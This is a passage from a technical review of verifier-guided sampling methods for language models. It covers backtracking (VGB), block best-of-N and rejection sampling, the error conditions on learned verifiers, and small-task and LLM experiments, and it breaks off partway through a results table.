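runs are enough to bring the expected reward within $\delta + \eta$ of the target's average reward.

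To see why, let $p$ be the target's probability of success. The successful outputs outside the excluded set have total target probability at least $p - \delta$, so each VGB run produces one of them with probability at least $(p-\delta)/F$. About $F$ runs are enough to make a success likely, and the logarithm controls the remaining chance of failure. The 2025 preprint mistakenly divides by $F$, giving the number of runs as $\log(1/\eta)/F$, which in the example above would be far less than one. Its proof requires the formula given here.

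With $\delta = \eta = 0.1$, the example needs about 159,000 runs to guarantee success at least 80% of the time. That many runs is impractical for the bracket task, where whole-output rejection needs about 36 attempts. The comparison changes when success becomes exponentially rare. On the three-letter task with 100 letters, both methods need on the order of $10^{19}$ letters, ignoring constants. With 200 letters, VGB with best-of-N needs about $10^{21}$ and whole-output rejection about $10^{37}$.

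Without an exact final reward, the last step has to rely on the verifier. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that drawing more candidates can then make the result worse, because selection favours outputs that the verifier scores too highly.

VGB can no longer get arbitrarily close to the target distribution, but its errors still don't build up as the output gets longer. If every score, including those of finished outputs, is within 20% of its true value, the walk settles on a distribution within 0.18 of the target at any output length.

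### Accuracy on the base model's usual outputs is not enough

The average condition is still demanding, so Rohatgi and colleagues examine three weaker conditions that ordinary training might meet. For each, they construct a task where the verifier satisfies the condition but no efficient algorithm can sample well.

The condition closest to normal practice averages the same two ratios over the base model's outputs instead of the target's. Training data comes from the base model, so statistical guarantees usually concern this average.

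In the construction, the base model writes $H$ random bits (for example, $H = 40$). The final reward is 0 unless the first 20 bits are all 0. Otherwise, the reward is $2^{-20}$ (about one millionth), plus 1 if the last 20 bits match a secret string. The learned value is exact for the first 20 bits. After that, it leaves out the secret string and is $2^{-20}$ for every text that starts with 20 zeros.

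The secret output has half of the target probability, because its reward of about 1 equals the combined reward of the million or so other outputs that start with 20 zeros. The learned value for this output is too low by a factor of about a million. But the base model generates it only once in about $10^{12}$ samples, so the error raises the average ratio of true to learned value under the base model by only one millionth. The average ratio under the target distribution is about 524,000.

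Because the learned value is the same for every possible secret, an algorithm with only the base model and this verifier can do no better than guess, however long it runs. For at least one secret, its chance of producing the right output is no more than one in a million, compared with one half under the target.

Here the algorithm is limited by a lack of information. If the final rewards were exact, it would be limited by search instead. It could write 20 zeros and test possible endings, but each failed test would rule out only one ending, so finding the secret would take about 524,000 tests on average. This number doubles with every two bits added to the output.

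### Small errors can hide rare successes

A second possible condition limits the difference between the learned and true values, instead of their ratio. Suppose that no score is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$\big|\hat V(x, y_{1:h}) - V^{*}(x, y_{1:h})\big| \le \varepsilon.$$

This condition depends on the scale of the rewards. Halving every reward and every score halves the error without changing the task. Rewards of 0 and 1 fix the scale, but the condition still fails when success is rare.

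Suppose again that the base model writes 40 random bits, and only one secret string is correct. The true value of a correct prefix of $h$ bits is $2^{h-40}$, and that of any other prefix is 0. The learned value is 0 for all prefixes of up to 20 bits and exact for longer ones. Its largest error is $2^{-20}$, or about one millionth.

The verifier's scores are enough to identify the secret, because the correct 21-bit prefix gets a positive score and the scores can guide every later choice. But an algorithm is limited by search, because it first has to find that prefix among about two million candidates, which takes about a million score lookups on average. An exact final reward does not help, since the verifier already scores finished outputs correctly.

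On the bracket task, regression would barely penalize such errors. A network that gives every prefix a score of 0 has a mean squared error of 0.028 against the recorded rewards, while one that always gives 0.028 has an error of 0.027. But the second average in the condition is infinite when every score is 0 and stays below about 36 when every score is 0.028.

### A repair when the difficulty is known

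Rohatgi and colleagues show that an additive limit can work if it is proportional to the base model's success rate on the prompt:

$$\big|\hat V(x, y_{1:h}) - V^{*}(x, y_{1:h})\big| \le \varepsilon\,V^{*}(x).$$

The repair adds the largest permitted error to every score:

$$\hat V'(x, y_{1:h}) = \hat V(x, y_{1:h}) + \varepsilon\,V^{*}(x).$$

The new score is never below the true value, so the average ratio for undervaluation is at most 1. For overvaluation, the original error adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the average and the correction adds another $\varepsilon$. The average condition therefore holds with $\kappa = 1 + 2\varepsilon$.

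Suppose every score in the bracket task is off by at most 0.014, half the success rate of 0.028. Adding 0.014 to each score then gives $\kappa = 2$. This correction can greatly overvalue a text whose true value is tiny, but the target produces such texts rarely, in proportion to their true value.

To apply the repair, a developer needs to know the success rate and an upper limit on the verifier's error. A success rate of 2.8% is easy to measure. Measuring a rate of one in a million takes millions of samples, and the verifier has to be accurate to within about a millionth.

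The limit must also hold for every prefix. If it holds only on average over the base model's outputs, the argument about overvaluation still works, but the one about undervaluation fails because a few scores may be so low that adding the constant does not raise them to the true value. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether some version of the averaged condition could be enough, and whether an algorithm could work without knowing the success rate.

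### Small squared error is not enough

The third condition applies to the exponential form of the target and limits the mean squared error of $\hat Q = \beta\log\hat V$, the learned value converted to the reward scale. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a task where this error is small under both the base model and the target, yet the verifier provides no information about half of the target distribution.

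For outputs of 100 bits, the construction works as follows:

1. The base model starts with a 0 only once in 100 million outputs. The other 99 bits are random.
2. The target starts with a 0 half the time. After an opening 0, each later bit matches a secret string except with probability one in 100 million. After an opening 1, the later bits are random.
3. The learned value is exact after an opening 1. After an opening 0, it gives every text the score that the correct prefix of that length should have.

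The target therefore produces the secret output almost half the time. The learned value is too high for every wrong continuation of an opening 0, but these texts are rare under both distributions, because the base model seldom starts with a 0 and the target seldom departs from the secret output after a 0. These probabilities give a root-mean-square error for full-length texts of about 0.000025 under the base model and 0.0000035 under the target, on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

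The verifier's scores for texts starting with 0 do not depend on the secret. Without the final reward, an algorithm has to guess 99 bits, so this is again a limit on information. The proof covers any fixed power of the error, so limiting the average cubed or fourth-power error would not help either.

This verifier fails the average condition because the condition applies to $\hat V$ itself, and converting rewards back to that scale requires exponentiating. Each wrong bit lowers the true reward by only 0.005 but multiplies $\hat V/V^{*}$ by about 100 million. The average of that ratio under the target is about $2^{98}$.

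An exact final reward would make this task easy. The reward drops by 0.005 for every wrong bit, so an algorithm could start with a 0 and flip the other bits one at a time, which would reveal the secret in about 100 lookups. Rohatgi and colleagues expect efficient sampling to remain impossible in general even with exact rewards, but they do not prove it, and a proof would need a different construction.

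The result also distinguishes long outputs from single choices. Rohatgi and colleagues note that Huang and colleagues have an efficient method for one-step outputs that only needs the verifier's mean squared error to be small under the base model. The method treats high scores cautiously because they may be mistaken. Over many steps, an early choice can lead to texts that the base model almost never writes, and the mean squared error under the base model gives no useful limit on the verifier's error for those texts.

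### Training for the condition that the theorems need

A low regression error on held-out samples therefore does not show that VGB's guarantees apply, because the verifier may still score the openings of successful outputs inaccurately, especially when the base model rarely produces them.

*VGB for Masked Diffusion Model*, a later paper, has the same gap between theory and training. It extends the random walk to models that can fill in or erase any position of an output. Its theory assumes that the learned value is within a fixed factor of the true value in every reachable state and that final rewards are exact, but its training still minimises mean squared error. For Sudoku, the paper replaces the trained verifier with a check of whether the digits entered so far break a rule. A grid can pass this check and still have no solution, in which case its score is too high by an infinite factor.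 The method still performs well on Sudoku, so a verifier can be useful without meeting the theoretical condition.

Zhu and Lu note that regression on final rewards naturally controls how far scores are from the true value, while reinforcement learning methods can train each score to agree with the scores one step later. The second approach more directly targets the small Bellman error that their theorems require. But they do not prove that either approach makes this error small enough for the theorems to apply.

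Contrastive training addresses the mismatch between the base model and the target. It raises the scores of prefixes drawn from the target and lowers those of prefixes that the current verifier scores too highly. Zhu and Lu describe a version that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target's distribution over prefixes to the verifier's. This divergence averages over the right texts, but it uses the logarithm of the ratio rather than the ratio itself. If a text has 0.1% of the target probability and the verifier underestimates it by a factor of a million, the divergence is only about 0.013, while the second average in the condition rises by 1,000.

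Contrastive training also needs the very samples from the target that the sampler is supposed to provide. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) obtains approximate samples with sequential Monte Carlo, guided by reward estimates from simulated completions. In one experiment, the researchers switched to guidance from the learned value partway through training to save computation. Results improved consistently as the switch moved from 25% to 50% to 75% of the way through training. Letting a verifier help select its own training examples takes less computation, but its early errors may affect which examples it learns from.

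A small trial of the sampler also cannot reliably replace checking the condition. In *ROC-N-Reroll*, Dorner and colleagues (2026) study rejection sampling and best-of-N for whole outputs with an imperfect verifier. They prove that low-compute results generally cannot predict high-compute results, and their experiments with Qwen and Llama models on mathematics problems support this. A likely reason is that with many draws, the result depends on the few highest-scoring outputs, which a small trial seldom includes.

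## Controlled experiments on small tasks with a known right distribution

Ordinary training does not guarantee the conditions that the theorems need, so experiments are needed to find out whether backtracking helps when the verifier is a trained network. Rohatgi and colleagues ran three experiments on tasks small enough for them to compute the target distribution or sample from it exactly. All three use a practical version of VGB that drops the random pauses and stops at the first finished output. Stopping early biases the outputs somewhat, as the two-letter example showed, so the experiments do not test exactly the algorithm in the theorems.

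### Three letters: bias that grows with length

In the three-letter task, an output is correct if it contains no c. The verifier's errors here come from training, whereas the earlier analysis assumed a fixed 20% bias towards the letter a. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a separate small network for each length of unfinished text, for outputs of five to ten letters, using 500, 1,000 or 10,000 completions from the base model. Longer outputs give the network far fewer correct examples to learn from, since about 66 of 500 random completions avoid c at five letters but only about nine do at ten.

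Both VGB and token-level guided sampling used the exact final reward for the last letter, and token-level sampling restarted whenever no option could succeed. Every output was therefore correct, so the comparison concerns only the distribution. For each trained verifier, the researchers drew ten times as many outputs as there are correct strings (10,240 outputs at ten letters) and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the observed frequencies from the target, a uniform distribution over the correct strings. Even a perfect sampler would have a divergence of about 0.05, because random counts vary.

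Over ten repetitions of each combination, VGB had consistently lower divergence than token-level sampling, with the largest advantage on the longer outputs. This agrees with the theory, but ten letters is very short, so the experiment cannot confirm how the errors grow over hundreds of tokens.

VGB's step count also roughly followed the theory. With 10,000 training completions, it grew approximately with the square of the length. According to Rohatgi and colleagues, it may grow considerably faster with small training sets. This fits VGB's guarantee, which allows more steps when the verifier is less accurate.

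### Groups of bits: a verifier that learns some positions late

The second experiment uses the task in which the last bit of each group shows whether the earlier bits contain an odd number of ones. An output is correct only if every group ends in 0. Rohatgi and colleagues used eight, nine or ten groups of four or five bits, so outputs were 32 to 50 bits long.

The networks learn to score a finished group long before they learn to judge the decisive bit just before its end. The last bit of each group is related to the reward on its own, so gradient descent learns it easily. One bit earlier, flipping any single bit of the group reverses the answer, so no bit on its own is related to the reward, and training makes little progress until the network finds the right combination. The researchers confirmed the delay by measuring how often token-level sampling made a fatal choice at each position,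 starting from 100 correct openings.

During that delay, VGB can use the late warning, unlike token-level sampling. A calculation with an idealised verifier shows how large the difference could be. Suppose the scores are correct at the end of each group, except that failed texts score very slightly above 0, and give no guidance about the decisive bit. Token-level sampling then has to finish each attempt before the exact final reward rejects it. With groups of four that each fail half the time, this takes about 8,200 steps on average for eight groups and 41,000 for ten, compared with about 1,300 and 2,000 for VGB.

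The measured results showed the same pattern. At regular points during training, Rohatgi and colleagues drew 100 outputs with each method and recorded the elapsed time, the steps, and the share of attempts that exceeded one minute. After the earliest checkpoints, VGB did better on all three measures, and its advantage grew with the number and size of the groups. The averages for time and steps exclude attempts that exceeded a minute, which were more common with token-level sampling, so they probably understate the difference.

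This is the only experiment in which the researchers show VGB outperforming on elapsed time as well as steps, but they compared it only with token-level sampling. Block rejection sampling would probably do well here too. With the same idealised verifier and eight candidates per four-bit block, it would get all ten groups right about 96% of the time, in 320 steps. The blocks would have to end where the groups do, which VGB does not require.

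### The bracket task

The third experiment compares backtracking with both block methods on the bracket task. Rohatgi and colleagues trained the base model, a small transformer, from scratch using code from Botta and colleagues. Each pair of brackets in the training strings was square with probability 0.8 and round with probability 0.2. The model completes typical openings almost perfectly, so a verifier has little to correct.

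For the main comparison, the researchers therefore picked a prefix at random from those that the model completed badly. This was the prefix of 16 round brackets used in the earlier examples. At least eight of the 16 are opening brackets, so if bracket types are independent, fewer than three training strings in a million would start with 16 round brackets.

They trained the verifier for 40 passes over its 10,000 example completions. This time the samplers relied on the verifier's scores to the end instead of getting the exact final reward, so they could produce incorrect outputs.

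The researchers drew 3,000 completions with each method and measured the share that were correct and the number of different correct strings. They ran each block method at all 25 combinations of block length (1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tokens) and number of candidates (2, 4, 8, 16 or 32). The table shows the main results. Its last column, calculated from their figures, gives the average number of steps per correct output.

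| Method | Accuracy | Distinct correct outputs | Steps per output | Steps per correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.028 | 43 | 17 | 607 |
| Token-level guided sampling | 0.580 | 132 | 17 | 29 |
| Block rejection sampling, 32 candidates of 8 tokens (its highest accuracy) | 0.693 | 132 | 544 | 785 |
| VGB | 0.932 | 137 | 393 | 422 |
| VGB with momentum | 0.964 | 120 | 78 | 81 |
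| Block best-of-N, 4 candidates of 1 token | 0.868 | 79 | 68 | 78 |
| Block best-of-N, 8 candidates of 1 token (its highest accuracy) | 0.975 | 18 | 136 | 139 |
| Block best-of-N, 32 candidates of 8 tokens | 0.899 | 70 | 544 | 605 |

No setting of either block method matched VGB in both accuracy and variety. Block rejection sampling kept the variety but never reached 70% accuracy. Some settings of block best-of-N slightly exceeded VGB's accuracy, but none of those produced more than 18 different correct strings. The comparison favored the block methods, since each had 25 settings to choose from and the settings with 32 candidates used more steps than VGB. The same pattern appeared at other stages of the verifier's training, except for the first few passes.

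VGB's gain over token-level sampling is almost entirely in accuracy. Token-level sampling produced 132 different strings among about 1,740 correct outputs, and VGB produced 137 among about 2,800. Several other settings also produced between 130 and 140, so the count does not distinguish well between the more varied methods. It also ignores how often each string appears.

Small mistakes accumulate quickly in token-level sampling. Its 58% success rate over 17 tokens corresponds to an average chance of only about 3% per token of making a fatal choice.

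These mistakes often come early. In a separate test with one opening and a verifier trained for 20 passes, Rohatgi and colleagues recorded where each output of token-level sampling first became impossible to complete correctly. The most common positions were the fourth, fifth, sixth and eighth of 17. On average, the verifier's scores fell rapidly after such a mistake, so a method that can erase tokens has a chance to remove it long before the end.

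### Why choosing harder made the results worse

With single-token blocks, raising the number of candidates from 8 to 32 reduced the accuracy of block best-of-N from 0.975 to 0.926 and the number of distinct correct outputs from 18 to 1. With 32 candidates, nearly 2,800 of the 3,000 outputs were the same string.

The loss of variety comes from the size of the pool. If the base model gives a token a probability of 10%, a pool of eight contains it 57% of the time and a pool of 32 contains it 97% of the time. Chance still decides which tokens are available at each position in a pool of eight, but a pool of 32 contains nearly every plausible token every time, so the method keeps choosing the one with the highest score.

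The loss of accuracy probably comes from tokens that the base model rarely proposes. The verifier was trained on few examples of them and may score some far too highly. A larger pool is more likely to contain one of these overrated tokens, which best-of-N then always picks. The error rates of 2.5% with 8 candidates, 3.6% with 16 and 7.4% with 32 fit this explanation. They are roughly what one would expect if the verifier overrated a fatal token that the base model proposes about once in 400 draws. The researchers did not test this directly.

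More of their results help show where the verifier makes errors. The last column of the next table is calculated from the base model's success rate of 2.8%.

| Candidates | Best-of-N, 1-token blocks: accuracy (distinct correct) | Rejection sampling, 1-token blocks: accuracy | Best-of-N, 16-token blocks: accuracy | Chance that at least one of that many complete outputs is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
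| 2 | 0.381 (109) | 0.207 | 0.054 | 0.055 |
| 4 | 0.868 (79) | 0.430 | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| 8 | 0.975 (18) | 0.527 | 0.206 | 0.203 |
| 16 | 0.964 (3) | 0.552 | 0.355 | 0.365 |
| 32 | 0.926 (1) | 0.546 | 0.584 | 0.597 |

A block of 16 tokens contains all the remaining brackets, so the sampler is choosing among complete strings. Its accuracy is almost equal to the chance that the candidate pool contains a correct one. The verifier must therefore recognise correct complete strings almost perfectly, and only the supply of good candidates limits the method. Block rejection sampling has almost the same accuracy with these long blocks (0.580 with 32 candidates), which supports this conclusion. The verifier's harmful errors are in its scores for shorter, incomplete strings.

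By contrast, the accuracy of single-token rejection sampling stops improving at about 0.55, close to the 0.58 of token-level sampling, because drawing more candidates does not correct the verifier's scores.

Rejection sampling is most accurate with blocks of intermediate length. With 32 candidates, accuracy rises from 0.546 with single tokens to 0.596, 0.645 and 0.693 with blocks of two, four and eight tokens, then drops to 0.580 with blocks of 16. This matches the trade-off derived earlier, in which longer blocks mean fewer choices but make good candidates scarcer.

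### Twelve openings, compared with exact sampling

A count of distinct strings is a crude measure of distribution, so Rohatgi and colleagues tested the distribution more directly in a second bracket experiment. They used 12 unusual openings, including the one from the main comparison. The base model succeeded on these openings between 1% and 10% of the time. The samplers now had the exact final reward for finished outputs, so every output was correct.

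For each opening, the researchers obtained 10,000 samples from the target distribution by whole-output rejection. They recorded how often each position in the completion held an opening bracket of either type, did the same for 1,000 outputs from each method, and added up the differences across positions. This measure can miss errors, because two samplers can have the same frequencies at every position and still produce different combinations of brackets. But there were too many possible completions to compare the full distributions reliably.

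From the fifth training pass onwards, VGB had a lower average error across the openings than token-level sampling. With the fully trained verifier, its error was lower on all 12 openings, and averaged 0.25 compared with 0.39 for token-level sampling. The error fell from 0.536 to 0.179 on one opening, but only from 0.324 to 0.300 on another.

VGB used fewer steps than whole-output rejection on 10 of the 12 openings, though rejection has no distributional error. Across all 12, VGB averaged about 416 steps per output and rejection averaged about 604.

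| Opening | Steps, whole-output rejection | Steps, VGB |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest for the base model | 276 | 315 |
| Third easiest | 426 | 438 |
| Second hardest | 853 | 379 |
| Hardest | 981 | 441 |

Rejection took fewer steps than VGB only on the openings in the first two rows. The number of steps rejection needs rises in inverse proportion to its chance of success, while VGB took between 315 and 508 steps throughout. The theory suggests a similar figure for VGB, since a walk with a perfect verifier would need an average of 17², or 289, moves to write 17 tokens.

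On openings this short, VGB's reduction in steps seems too small to justify an approximate distribution. Someone who has a checker for finished outputs and cares about the distribution could get exact samples with about 45% more steps. The argument for VGB depends on longer or harder tasks, where success is so rare that whole-output rejection becomes infeasible. Success is not nearly that rare on any of the 12 openings.

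### Momentum saves steps but loses the distributional gain

Momentum, which discourages the walk from turning back, cut the average number of steps on the main opening from 393 to 78. Rohatgi and colleagues describe the saving as nearly an order of magnitude, though these figures give a factor of about five.

Every completed output has 17 more additions than erasures, so we can work out how many of each the walk made. Ordinary VGB added about 205 tokens and erased about 188 per output, while VGB with momentum added about 47 and erased about 30. With momentum, accuracy was slightly higher (0.964 against 0.932), but the number of distinct correct strings fell from 137 to 120.

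Across the 12 openings, the version with momentum had about the same distributional error as token-level sampling, so the faster walk erased enough to escape dead ends but kept the bias among the correct outputs. It works well for a user who only needs correct answers with reasonable variety, because it produced 120 distinct strings, compared with 18 from block best-of-N at similar accuracy, and it used fewer steps. But if the user needs the right distribution, momentum removes the main reason to choose VGB over token-level sampling.

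### How far the results reach

The main bracket comparison uses one opening, one base model and one trained verifier. With 3,000 outputs per setting, sampling noise in the accuracies is at most about one percentage point, but this does not include variation from retraining the verifier or choosing another opening. The 12-opening experiment includes neither block method, so the evidence that VGB beats them in the bracket task comes from the single opening in the main comparison.

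The value of VGB's higher accuracy also depends on whether anyone can check the finished output. A few lines of code can check a bracket string, so token-level sampling can be repeated until it succeeds. This takes about 29 steps on average to produce a correct string, compared with 422 for VGB and 81 for VGB with momentum. Its outputs are biased, but they include no fewer distinct strings. High accuracy on the first attempt matters more when the learned verifier is the only way to check the output.

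Step counts also don't account for differences in the work per step. In the bracket task, each step of VGB scores all eight possible next tokens: four brackets, start and end markers, and two unused tokens. Without caching, 393 steps would take about 3,100 calls to the verifier. A block method with 32 candidates of eight tokens scores only complete blocks and needs about 96. VGB can need fewer calls to the base model, however, because when it erases a token, it returns to a text whose next-token probabilities it has already computed. If the program stores them, VGB needs at most about 206 calls to the base model, while the block method needs 544.

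The difference in waiting time is larger, because VGB makes its 393 moves one after another, while a parallel block method needs about 17 token steps at any block length. This difference matters most to someone waiting for a single answer. When thousands of outputs are needed, the walks can run at the same time, and total computation matters more than the wait for each output.

The comparison also leaves out the computation needed to build the verifier. Generating its 10,000 training completions for one opening took 170,000 token steps, and about 280 of those completions were already correct and so were exact samples from the target. On this opening, VGB saves roughly 200 steps per output compared with whole-output rejection, so it would have to produce about 860 outputs to save as many steps as the training data took. A verifier that worked for many prompts would spread those steps over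 more outputs, but the bracket experiments used networks trained for a particular opening.

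## Tests on language models: drawing and rejecting blocks

Pretrained language models generate replies of hundreds or thousands of tokens, which are too long for researchers to compute the target distribution as they could for short strings of letters. Experiments on these models therefore measure reward or accuracy, and provide little evidence about whether a method preserves the variety of the base model's correct outputs. Most of these experiments also keep the highest-scoring block, as block best-of-N does, instead of choosing a block at random in proportion to its learned value.

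### Early tests on chat replies

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of block best-of-N. The base model was a small version of Google's PaLM 2, and the verifier was a fine-tuned copy of it. In the first task, the final reward depended only on the reply's length, and longer replies earned more. Choosing among six candidates for each block produced replies about as long as choosing among 50 complete replies did, while generating roughly an eighth as much text.

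The two methods also departed from the base model by a similar amount, as estimated by an upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence rather than its exact value. Each choice among $B$ candidates adds at most $\log B - (B-1)/B$ to the divergence. This is 0.96 for six candidates and 2.93 for 50, so three choices among six have about the same total bound as one choice among 50.

Block selection did less well on helpfulness and harmlessness, where a larger PaLM 2 model judged the replies. It clearly improved on the base model but did not match best-of-N over complete replies. Token-level guidance hardly helped. The same was true for summaries of Reddit posts. One possible reason block selection fell short of best-of-N is that it used a weaker verifier. Best-of-N used the reward model itself, which agreed with human preferences on 71% of test pairs. Block selection used a value function trained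 to predict that model's scores, which agreed on only 63%.

Mudgal and colleagues trained one verifier by the usual regression on final rewards and a second by matching each score to the average score one token later. On the length task, block selection worked well only with the second verifier. The first made much noisier predictions, which the researchers suspect caused its poor results. Noise is particularly harmful to a sampler that always keeps the highest-scoring block.

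### Cutting the text where a phrase ends

*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the base model's uncertainty to decide where each block ends. It does this because its verifier, an ordinary reward model trained on complete replies, may misjudge text that breaks off mid-phrase.

Before each new token, the program computes the entropy of the base model's next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are plausible. Entropy tends to be low inside a phrase and to rise where a new one starts. When entropy reaches a set threshold, the program ends the segment at the previous token. The program also ends any segment that reaches a maximum length, such as 32 tokens. The researchers recommend a threshold that divides each reply into five to ten segments.

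The reward model then scores the text with the new segment attached. If the score is $s$ and the current threshold is $\tau$, the sampler accepts the segment with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \exp\left(\frac{s-\tau}{\beta}\right)\right\}.$$

The method discards each rejected segment and draws another. With the researchers' setting of $\beta = 0.7$, it always accepts a segment that reaches the threshold and has a 37% chance of accepting one that falls 0.7 points short. The threshold starts halfway between the prompt's score and a chosen goal, then rises linearly to the goal as the reply gets longer, because longer texts tend to score higher.

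This method is closer to textbook rejection sampling than choosing from a fixed pool of candidates is, because the sampler never has to accept the best of a bad set. But the threshold is not an upper bound on the scores, and all segments above it are equally likely to be accepted. The method therefore does not sample exactly from the target distribution, even if every score is correct.

The researchers tested whether complete segments reduce verifier error by scoring the openings of replies that people had already compared. When the openings ended at points of high entropy, the reward model picked the preferred reply almost as accurately as it did from the full text, and more accurately than when they ended at fixed lengths. Their scores also correlated more closely with those of the full replies. A simpler rule that cuts at full stops worked slightly better in one comparison, with a GPT-4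 rating of 7.80 out of 10 against 7.66, but needed 55% more calls to the base model. The benefit therefore seems to come from complete phrases, which the entropy rule finds with fewer calls.

A test of parallel generation supports the same conclusion. To process four prompts together, the program cut all four replies at the same moment, based on their average entropy. The average reward fell from 12.17 to 9.74.

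On the helpfulness task, Li and colleagues' sampler took 76 minutes to generate 100 replies with Llama 7B, while best-of-20 took 235 minutes. The improvement in quality is harder to judge because the same reward model guided the sampler and scored the results. With Mistral 7B, the average reward rose from 7.61 with best-of-N to 12.49 with the sampler, but GPT-4's rating rose only from 7.45 to 7.65. Much of the extra reward may therefore reflect how this particular reward model scores replies.

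Both sets of results are now mainly of historical interest. The base models are small and old, and the replies in the second study had at most 128 tokens. Later experiments use mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer, and some use reasoning longer than ten thousand tokens. Later methods have also improved on the plain block method of Mudgal and colleagues, in which all candidates continue a single text.

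### What block selection adds to a vote

In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a method that extends many partial solutions at once. With a budget of 256, it keeps 128 partial solutions, draws two continuations of each, and always carries forward the 128 highest-scoring texts. For larger budgets, it divides the work among several independent searches. It then chooses the final answer by a vote among the finished solutions, weighting each by its learned value.

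The base model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The verifier had the same number of parameters, and the researchers trained it on 2.5 million completions from random points in earlier solutions. It predicts whether a completion will be correct, incorrect or unfinished at the length limit, and the search uses the predicted probability that the completion will be correct. The test problems came from four high-school competitions with 30 problems each.

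A single solution from the base model was correct 19.4% of the time. The published results allow a step-by-step account of the improvement at a budget of 256 solutions:

1. An unweighted vote over complete solutions raised accuracy to 39.7%.
2. Weighting the votes by learned value raised it to 43.2%.
3. Selecting blocks during generation, followed by the same weighted vote, raised it to 45.7%.

Block selection therefore accounts for 2.5 of the 26.3 percentage points. On 120 problems, that is a difference of three problems, and the reported uncertainties are 1.0 point for the guided search and 1.4 for the weighted vote. (The abstract gives the budget as 64, but the results table gives 256.)

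A separate test suggests that the verifier's choice of blocks helps. The researchers kept the search and the final weighted vote but picked the intermediate blocks at random, and accuracy was lower than when the verifier chose them, across the budgets they tried. When they replaced the final vote with best-of-N, block selection no longer gave the same benefit, probably because best-of-N relies on a single top score, which may be wrong, while a vote also uses the agreement between solutions.

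The same experiments show how the benefit depends on the verifier. The table compares four verifiers with the same base model and generation budget.

| Verifier | Weighted vote over complete solutions | Block selection, then weighted vote | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value model trained for this study, 1.5 billion parameters | 43.2% | 45.7% | 2.5 |
| Reward model trained on pairs from the same data, 1.5 billion | 40.6% | 42.3% | 1.7 |
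| Math-Shepherd, 7 billion | 41.2% | 41.6% | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7 billion | 39.8% | 40.2% | 0.4 |

The two larger verifiers hardly improved on the unweighted vote. Wang and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model's long solutions differ too much from the texts other developers used to train these verifiers. Training a verifier on text similar to the base model's output seems to matter more here than the verifier's size.

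Part of the gain may come from avoiding unfinished solutions. Up to half of the base model's solutions reached the limit of 16,384 tokens, and the verifier learned to treat this as a failure. Guided solutions averaged 11,219 tokens, compared with 12,793 without guidance.

The advantage was less consistent with larger base models, which the researchers guided with the same small verifier. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 56.4% at a budget of 128, compared with 50.5% for an unweighted vote. A 14-billion-parameter model reached 61.0% at a budget of 64, compared with 59.6% for an unweighted vote. On one of the four competitions, guidance lowered the larger model's accuracy from 67.0% to 59.6%. These comparisons measure block selection and vote weighting together, so selection alone could have a smaller effect.

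*KARL* (2026), from Databricks, describes an agent that answers questions by searching collections of documents. The agent outperformed Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a set of six benchmarks when it made three parallel attempts per question, and it matched Opus 4.6 when it made ten. These results come from running whole attempts in parallel, so they are not evidence about selecting blocks within an attempt.

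### Block length at a fixed budget

With the number of candidates fixed, a block method generates roughly the same amount of text at any block length, so the length mainly affects how often the verifier intervenes. Wang and colleagues compared lengths from 16 to 16,384 tokens on the 30 problems of one competition, AIME 2024. Blocks of 4,096 tokens, only four to a solution of maximum length, gave the highest accuracy at all three budgets shown, and shorter blocks did worse.

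This fits the theory that fewer choices give an imperfect verifier fewer chances to do harm. Such long blocks are practical here because the base model often makes useful progress over thousands of tokens, so even two candidates may include a good one. But in the three-letter task, almost every 16-letter candidate was useless.

Much shorter blocks worked well for chat replies. An experiment in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) aimed to raise the lowest of several rewards on 1,024 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Choosing among four candidates for each 16-token block scored higher than choosing among 16 complete replies of 256 tokens, and it generated a quarter as much text. However, it called the verifier more often because it made up to 16 choices per reply.

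Mudgal and colleagues found that longer blocks, up to 32 tokens, gave better results on helpfulness. But they compared methods at the same estimated divergence from the base model, and their estimate grows with the number of blocks. Shorter blocks would therefore look worse even if their actual divergence were no larger. When they fixed the number of candidates instead, block selection beat best-of-N over complete replies from a fine-tuned model on the length task. The two methods were about equal on helpfulness when both used a fine-tuned base model.

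### Sampling partial solutions by score

In *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs*, Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) choose at random instead of taking the maximum. They use a form of sequential Monte Carlo, and each block is one step of a written solution. After each step, the sampler scores every particle (partial solution) and draws a new set from them with probability proportional to $\exp(\text{score})$.

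This rule only weakly favors high-scoring particles in any one round. If scores lie between 0 and 1, as the paper's definition implies, a particle that scores 0.9 is 2.2 times as likely to be drawn as one that scores 0.1, compared with nine times if probability were proportional to the score itself. But the preference compounds because the sampler applies the rule after every step. The sequential Monte Carlo methods in the theory section avoid this compounding by dividing each new score by the previous one. This version does not, so their guarantees do not cover it.

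The researchers used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM as the verifier. They compared their method with weighted best-of-N over complete solutions and with diverse verifier tree search (DVTS), which runs independent searches and keeps the highest-scoring steps in each. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, with a budget of 64 solutions.

| Base model | One solution | Weighted best-of-N | DVTS, keeps the maximum | Particles, sampled by score |
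|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8% | 47.8% | 52.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9% | 59.0% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0% | 82.8% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6% | 84.6% | 85.4% | 87.0% |

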